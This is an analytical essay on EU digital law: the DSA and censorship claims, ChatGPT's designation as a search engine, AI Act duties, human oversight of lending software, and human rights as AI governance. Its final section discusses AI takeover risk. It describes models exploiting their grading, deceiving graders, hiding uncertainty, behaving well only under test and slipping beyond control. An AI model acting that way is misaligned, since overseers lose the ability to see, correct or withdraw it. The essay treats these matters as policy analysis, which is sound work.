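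The DSA also governs how platforms apply their private rules. Article 14(4) requires them to take users' fundamental rights into account, including freedom of expression. *When in Doubt, For Freedom of Expression* (Ollig, 2026) draws on a dissertation that treats this provision as the basis of a constitution for platforms. The provision would have changed the discussions Kettemann observed at Facebook in 2019, where no employee cited a concrete human rights norm.

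These rights help only people who use them, and most users will not contest a comment's deletion through several stages. The independence of the dispute bodies is also in question. The Irish regulator certified Appeals Centre Europe as independent, but an article on Verfassungsblog points to its financial and structural ties to Meta.

The largest services must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content, harm to minors and threats to fundamental rights, elections or public security. Pfitzer (2026) adds in *ChatGPT wird VLOSE* that they must pay for a yearly independent audit, give vetted researchers access to data and offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

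### Is the DSA a censorship law?

In February 2025, US vice-president J.D. Vance warned of digital censorship in Europe in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. That July, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report whose title says that the DSA "compels global censorship". In a later text, the committee's staff argued that the law grew out of decades of European efforts to silence political opposition. The Austrian Parliament printed that text in German as part of a minority report.

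The charge is more convincing without the claim about motives. The law can suppress speech without any official ordering a deletion. The Commission can impose very large fines on a company that does too little about risks to public debate and elections, and lawful posts can contribute to those risks. A company that is unsure how much it must do has reason to remove more than the law requires. If it applies the same rules everywhere, Americans lose lawful speech too, a point Godefridi (2026) makes about American users of X in *The Digital Services Act*.

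Kettemann and Schulz replied in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung in March 2026, in an article that HIIG announced as *This is not censorship!* (2026). Their July essay for HIIG, which sets out the argument in English, explains that censorship in German law means state control of publications before they appear, in order to suppress unwelcome political speech. They argue that the DSA does not impose such control, which the constitution forbids. They add that European law has never treated free expression as absolute. The European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society, whereas American law protects much more speech, including Holocaust denial.

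Kettemann and Schulz dispute the claim that trusted flaggers, fact-checkers and publicly funded campaign groups are censors. Trusted flaggers report posts, but the platform decides whether to remove them. Fact-checks have no specific legal effect, and the campaign groups cannot delete anything. Kettemann and Schulz also accuse the critics of double standards, citing Brendan Carr, the chair of the US broadcasting regulator, who publicly pressed Disney to take the comedian Jimmy Kimmel off the air.

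The reply refutes the claim that European officials operate a censorship machine. The €120 million fine on X in December 2025, for example, was for transparency failures. But a definition of censorship limited to control before publication does not address concerns about pressure to delete content afterwards, and Carr's conduct is not evidence about the DSA. The July essay also leaves open the question of how American users are affected. European law does not generally require a platform to delete worldwide what is illegal only in Europe, as the Austrian Facebook case illustrated, but a company may find a single global rule cheaper.

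Kettemann and Schulz concede much of the stronger charge. They warn that fear of sanctions may lead platforms to remove or demote more than the law requires. They also worry that the risk duties turn social conflicts into compliance exercises, in which companies, auditors and regulators decide what speech is acceptable. These concerns are hard to reconcile with their statement that overblocking is evidence of private power and not of state censorship. If the law makes it safer for platforms to restrict too much speech than to judge it accurately, the state shares responsibility for the overblocking. Kettemann and Schulz sensibly propose that regulators tell platforms that careless overblocking can itself be a systemic risk.

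The dispute is about how much lawful speech disappears because of the DSA. The 2019 forum data support Kettemann and Schulz in one respect, since moderators deleted many harmless posts and rarely referred to the law. But the data predate the DSA, so they cannot measure its effect.

Other critics think the EU has been too lenient. Falkner (2026), in *Favouring Platforms over Citizens?*, questions whether the DSA deserves its reputation as a rights-driven law. Belzig (2026), in *Zunehmende Zensur auf Meta-Plattformen*, reports that progressive posts in particular are disappearing from Meta's services and that European law does not yet protect users enough. Meanwhile, the censorship charge has weakened enforcement in at least one member state. In *Was hinter dem Veto des polnischen Präsidenten steckt*, netzpolitik.org reports that Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed a law needed to implement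 the DSA fully.

### Human review of automated decisions

The DSA allows a platform to delete the comment about the EU automatically, before any person has read it, provided that the platform tells the author that it used automation. Platforms must also publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rates. Human review is compulsory only if the author complains. Qualified staff must then supervise the decision, and the platform may not rely on automated tools alone.

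Kettemann and Schulz see better cooperation between people and machines as one way to reduce overblocking. They refer to a 2025 code of conduct on such cooperation by Kettemann, Mosene, Stenzel and three others. Such a code has no legal force of its own, so its effect depends on whether platforms adopt it or regulators use it to interpret the DSA.

Whether human review can work depends on how much time each post needs. Wagner and colleagues report that moderators at Cognizant, a former Facebook contractor, had about 30 seconds for each item. At that speed, reviewing the roughly 1.3 million items that Facebook removed each day around 2021 would have taken about 1,350 people working eight-hour shifts, or about 13,500 at five minutes an item. When the law students had to read the surrounding conversation, they took between 22 seconds and 43 minutes to reach a decision.

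A large company could therefore have staff look briefly at every removal, but could hardly have them assess the legality of each one. It can review complaints carefully as long as few people complain. Volume is only part of the problem, though. The German forum deleted about 2,500 posts a day, few enough for five or six people to review at a minute each, yet its human moderators still made decisions that lawyers could not justify. Human review achieves little if the reviewers have no training and no clear rule to apply.

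Wagner and colleagues suggest that moderators record how sure they are, so that the platform can pass doubtful cases to a specialist. In their own study, the coders were less than highly certain about 168 of 1,600 posts. Many platforms could manage to send a tenth of all cases to specialists. A specialist would see the comment about the EU if the first moderator was unsure or the automated system gave it a low confidence score. Specialists would not see mistakes made with high confidence, so the platform should also have them check a random sample of the remaining cases.

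Language models also complicate review. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) draws on the legal distinction between a rule, such as a speed limit of 50, and a standard, such as a ban on reckless driving. Facebook's hate speech policy became more like a list of rules over the years, but Keydar and colleagues argue that the models enforcing it behave more as if applying a standard, because they adapt to the context of each post. They call the result "rules by the millions", a vast number of tiny rules that nobody wrote down or can inspect, and they think platforms have adopted the technology faster than people can monitor it.

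If they are right, the explanation the DSA requires may cite a clause that had little to do with how the model reached its decision. A human reviewer can still judge whether the comment broke that clause, which matters most to the commenter. Checking whether the model treats similar comments alike requires a test on many posts rather than a review of one case. Wagner and colleagues had lawyers judge a random sample without knowing the platform's decisions, and this method would suit a language model as well as a human team. A current model might well do better than the forum's moderators did.

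### ChatGPT and the limits of a law for platforms

Disinformation is hard to address with a law built around illegal content, because false statements are often lawful. A lie about a named person may be illegal, but a false claim about vaccines or migration usually is not, so reporting it as illegal should fail. Kettemann and Schulz oversimplify when they name disinformation, alongside hate speech, as a point where free expression reaches its limits. The DSA deals with lawful falsehoods mainly through the risk duties it places on the largest services. Kettemann co-wrote a 2025 study of systemic risks and disinformation for Germany's regulator, the Federal Network Agency, which he and Schulz cite to support their point that overblocking can be a systemic risk too. A service that uses AI to filter out falsehoods should therefore also count the lawful posts it removes by mistake.

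Generative AI adds a further difficulty because a chatbot writes its own answers. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million. Lawyers disagreed about whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because services should be classified by what they do for their users.

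On 31 August 2026, the Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to receive this status. By then OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Xinhua reports in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) that the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT answers users' queries and can search the web to do so. Pfitzer adds that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a hybrid service and expects OpenAI to comply by January 2027.

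OpenAI will then have to examine how ChatGPT might affect elections, public security, fundamental rights and its users' mental health, and reduce the risks it finds. But the DSA's rules on giving reasons, handling complaints and dispute bodies apply to services that host or publish users' content, not to search engines as such. If ChatGPT spreads a falsehood about someone, that person therefore does not gain the rights of a user whose Facebook comment was deleted. That could change if the Commission or a court treats some of ChatGPT's functions as those of a platform, which Pfitzer considers an open question.

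## AI regulation, human rights and the dispute over catastrophic risk

The DSA covers ChatGPT as a search engine. The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk, covers the model behind ChatGPT, as well as systems that sort job applicants or score borrowers. Many of the Act's strictest rules do not apply yet.

### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

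Müller and Kettemann (2024), in *European Approaches to the Regulation of Digital Technologies*, explain the AI Act's risk classes as the Commission proposed them in 2021. The final Act kept the basic scheme. It bans some uses, such as manipulating people's will or scoring citizens for their behaviour. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs a safety assessment, or if it is used in one of eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control quality and register the system. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. Spam filters and similar tools have no special duties.

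This scheme sorts systems by use, which does not work well for a model that people can use for almost anything. Lawmakers therefore added rules for general-purpose models. Providers must generally document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure it against attack and report serious incidents.

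In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed much of this. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo sets out the new deadlines in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, from the Future of Life Institute, gives the dates for general-purpose models.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Original bans, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
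| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 |
| New ban on AI made to produce intimate images without consent | December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the listed areas | December 2027, instead of August 2026 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2028, instead of August 2027 |

The Commission can now demand documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model, order its withdrawal and impose fines. But if a company rejects an applicant with the help of software in December 2026, the applicant cannot yet rely on the high-risk rules.

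Raposo welcomes the new ban but thinks the delay solves little. The standards that companies need to prove compliance are unfinished, and too few bodies are qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once. Amnesty International, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, objects that the delay rolls back people's protection. Both can be right, since a company cannot easily comply without a usable standard, and the people its system assesses bear the risk in the meantime.

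Kettemann's published support for the Act is clear but general. In *The Rights We Have Are Always On*, Kettemann and Böck (2024) recommend the European approach worldwide. They like that it combines human rights duties with transparency, risk assessment and a duty to reduce risks, and they want bans on surveillance technology that human rights law could never justify. They do not test the recommendation against the Act's individual provisions. In their own proposal on AI, they list dangers such as bias and election manipulation but do not say what rule should deal with each.

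Müller and Kettemann criticize the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, for wording so vague in places that, five years on, 55 cases had reached the European Court of Justice. They also say national authorities enforced it slowly, differently or sometimes not at all. The same criticism applies to the AI Act, which also uses broad terms and relies on national authorities for much of its enforcement. Companies and citizens may therefore wait years to learn what some of its duties mean.

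### Who decides on a loan

"Human oversight", which the Act requires, is one of these broad terms. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, avoid trusting them too much, and overrule or stop them. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

In *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and five colleagues, including Kettemann, examined what such a person can do in practice. They studied German consumer loans of up to about one million euros, where a bank's software combines the applicant's finances with an outside credit score, usually from the agency Schufa. The software then shows the adviser a green, yellow or red light. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means refusal. Yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who can look at further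 evidence and decide largely independently of the software.

One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment easily covered the gap. The rating system had no category for this and treated him as having no income. A person who understood the situation could approve the loan anyway. Another bank employee recalled handling a home loan manually for parents on parental leave.

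To find out what makes such interventions possible, the researchers first built a model of the lending process from the literature. They revised it after a discussion with 13 experts and again after 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors and representatives of Schufa and the German financial regulator.

The result is a list of fourteen factors, seven about the people and seven about the technology. An analyst needs real freedom to reassess a case. Someone paid for accurate forecasts may be more cautious than someone paid for the volume of loans. Staff who fear punishment for mistakes may find it safer to follow the software. Experience helps them work faster but can also lead to prejudice. On the technical side, a form without room for unusual circumstances leaves out facts that a reviewer needs. The software must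 also refer doubtful cases to a reviewer, and the bank must record its errors and correct them.

Several employees mistook the software for AI, but managers explained that it followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. Züger and colleagues conclude that staff who overestimate a system are badly placed to challenge it. They also warn against assuming that human judgement is better. One adviser described colleagues who refused a creditworthy customer because another firm in the same industry had once defaulted.

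The study identifies plausible influences but does not measure their effects. It does not count how often analysts overruled the software or compare how their loans performed. Many of the interviewees also had a professional stake in the value of human judgement. Züger and colleagues call for comparisons with fully automated lending.

They do not discuss the AI Act's oversight duty, but their findings suggest how a company could formally comply with it while undermining oversight in practice. A bank might train its analysts and give them authority to overrule the software, then pay bonuses that discourage them from doing so. An inspector would therefore have to examine pay, workload and the treatment of mistakes as well as the software.

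The Act might not cover the software in the study. Its high-risk list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, but its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The GDPR partly fills this gap. In the Schufa case, the European Court of Justice held that a decision can count as fully automated even when a person formally makes it, if that person "draws strongly" on the automated result. A bank therefore cannot avoid the GDPR's limits on automated decisions just by having an employee approve the result. This protection already applies, while the Act's oversight duty for credit scoring starts in December 2027.

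### Human rights as a basis for global rules

Kettemann turns to human rights for rules that reach beyond Europe. He and Böck argue that AI does not call for new human rights, because the existing ones are general enough and already bind states. In 2012 the UN Human Rights Council declared that the rights people have offline also deserve protection online. *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights* places this declaration at the start of the UN's work on the subject.

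Kettemann and Böck give the example of the Dutch tax authorities, who used information about nationality in an AI system that helped them reclaim child benefits, especially from migrant families. The ban on discrimination already covered this. They think the Netherlands needed better oversight of the system rather than a new right. They also fear that a new catalogue of rights would complicate the law and weaken existing protection.

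However, they come close to making an exception for internet access, which they call a fairly new right that has grown out of older ones. It is therefore hard to separate interpreting an old right from creating a new one. *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law* argues that digital rights are already changing human rights law, and that this change may make human rights law less politically acceptable. Interpreting existing treaties is faster than negotiating a new one, but a government that signed a treaty decades ago may still dispute what lawyers now find in it.

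Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, gives further reasons to start from human rights. Companies often promise "fairness", but the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has counted at least 21 definitions of it. Courts and campaigners have argued for decades about what equality and discrimination mean, which narrows the range of definitions. Human rights also give countries that compete over AI a common vocabulary, so companies have less to gain from moving to the country with the weakest rules.

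The *Research Handbook on Human Rights and Digital Technology*, which Kettemann co-edited in 2019 and again in 2025, extends the argument to the design of technology. In *Introduction to the Research Handbook on Human Rights and Digital Technology*, Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues (2025) want developers to consider rights at every stage of production. They reject the habit of trading one right against another, such as privacy against security, and accept a restriction on a right only if no milder one would achieve its legitimate purpose. They say that success depends simply on the willingness of those involved. That understates the difficulty, since a company may be unwilling because respecting a right costs it money.

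States can force an unwilling company to act, but they are slow to agree. They have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2014 and still have no binding treaty on them. Kettemann and Böck favour multistakeholder governance for AI and other digital risks, which brings in people who know the technology. One of their models is the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that can spread ideas but takes no decisions, so it cannot stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

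The AI Act combines the two approaches. Legislators set the duties, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance. This keeps a public authority in charge while using outside expertise, but it can also be slow, as the unfinished standards show.

According to HIIG, Kettemann has advised UNESCO. In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI. Su criticises an early draft for assuming that AI benefits humanity and not addressing whether some systems should exist at all.

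Kettemann and Böck do ask that question about weapons that choose and kill their targets without a human decision. The law of war requires someone to judge in each case whether a killing is justified. They argue that a machine cannot make this judgement as a reasoning person would, so its "decision" is arbitrary and violates the right to life. The argument is strongest for weapons that target people, but their definition also includes missile defence systems, which makes the argument too broad.

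### Can human rights bind a company?

Human rights treaties apply mainly to states. Under the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid causing harm, but nobody can enforce the principles in court. Su therefore doubts that human rights law alone will restrain a company when its commercial interests conflict with those rights. She describes how Arkansas used an algorithm that drastically cut home care for severely disabled people until a court stopped it. That case was against a government rather than a company, and people in countries with weak courts have no such remedy.

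Kettemann and Böck acknowledge that the big platforms have long been reluctant to respect human rights. They propose applying these rights "horizontally", meaning between private parties, and cite the DSA and the AI Act as examples. This is a good answer for Europe, where companies obey because a statute lets a regulator punish them. It doesn't solve the problem of enforcement where no legislature has passed such a law.

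Su also objects that companies can co-opt human rights by commissioning an assessment, treating it as a formality and later using it to defend themselves against people they have harmed. Facebook ordered a human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar after UN investigators linked the company to hatred against the Rohingya minority. The researchers Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal found that the assessment did not adequately examine the most important effects.

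This objection also applies to the European laws that Kettemann recommends, because they rely heavily on companies assessing their own risks. He and Schulz expressed a similar worry about the DSA. The Commission can evaluate AI models itself, which offers some protection if it has the staff to do so. Rights also protect people even when a company has followed the required procedure, so a completed assessment does not make discrimination by an AI system lawful.

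### The "killing machine" and the loss of control

In early 2026 the news magazine *Der Spiegel* published a cover story that compared AI to the atomic bomb and called it a potential "killing machine". According to the story, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 25 percent. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put it at 10 to 20 percent. That March, Kettemann and Frederik Efferenn replied in HIIG's *Forget the “killing machine”* (2026).

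They object that the magazine conflated very different things, including language models used in cyberattacks, drones over Ukraine and Chinese robots, and tied them to a general human-level intelligence that does not exist. They add that the percentages cannot be checked scientifically. Their main argument is that machines have no intentions and do not act on their own. People build them, choose their data and put them to use, so people remain responsible for the results.

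Kettemann and Efferenn think the more serious dangers develop gradually in ordinary settings, such as when software schedules shifts by criteria that workers never see or repeats old prejudices when it guides the police. They want institutions that enable the right people to question a system, and "humble" systems that stop and request help when a case is too hard. The yellow light in the lending study is an example of such a feature. They write that banks use statistical models trained on past credit decisions, but the lending study found that the banks' own systems followed simple rules.

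Writing for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp make a related argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but reject the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. They also criticise calculations that multiply a tiny chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people, because these make almost any present injustice look unimportant.

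That criticism does not apply to a warning about the next few years. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. If Christiano is right, the danger threatens people alive today, and taking it seriously requires no calculation about distant generations.

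Kettemann and Efferenn are right that nobody can verify a figure such as 25 percent, and the same is true of Christiano's three years. But a lack of reliable odds does not make the risk small. Saying that machines have no intentions does not help much either, because a model that has learned to deceive its graders can do damage whether or not it wants anything in the human sense.

The argument from responsibility also confuses the question of who must answer for a system with the question of who can stop it. A company may be fully responsible for a model that it can no longer control. Holding its managers liable would be of little use after an AI takeover. Even for smaller accidents, the AI Act leaves compensation to other laws, as Universität Würzburg's overview of EU digital law notes. The EU's new product liability directive expressly covers AI systems.

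The "humble" system has a similar weakness. A bank's software shows a yellow light because managers wrote a rule for it. A model that has learned to game its tests might hide its uncertainty, or behave well only when it appears to be under test. Human reviewers would then see few of the cases that should alarm them. Kettemann and Efferenn reply in general terms that more capable machines need better institutions and at least as much human oversight. Their reply assumes that the institutions can still see what the machine is doing and switch it off, which Christiano doubts.

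Legal responsibility can still help if it comes early enough. Before release, a developer can run tests, let outsiders check them and decide not to go ahead, and the law can punish a developer that skips these steps. The AI Act already includes some of this. Its recitals list "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of the most powerful models, and providers of those models must assess and reduce such risks. The law that Kettemann recommends to the world therefore already treats loss of control as a matter for regulation. But the Commission's strongest remedy, ordering a model's withdrawal, works only while people can still withdraw it.
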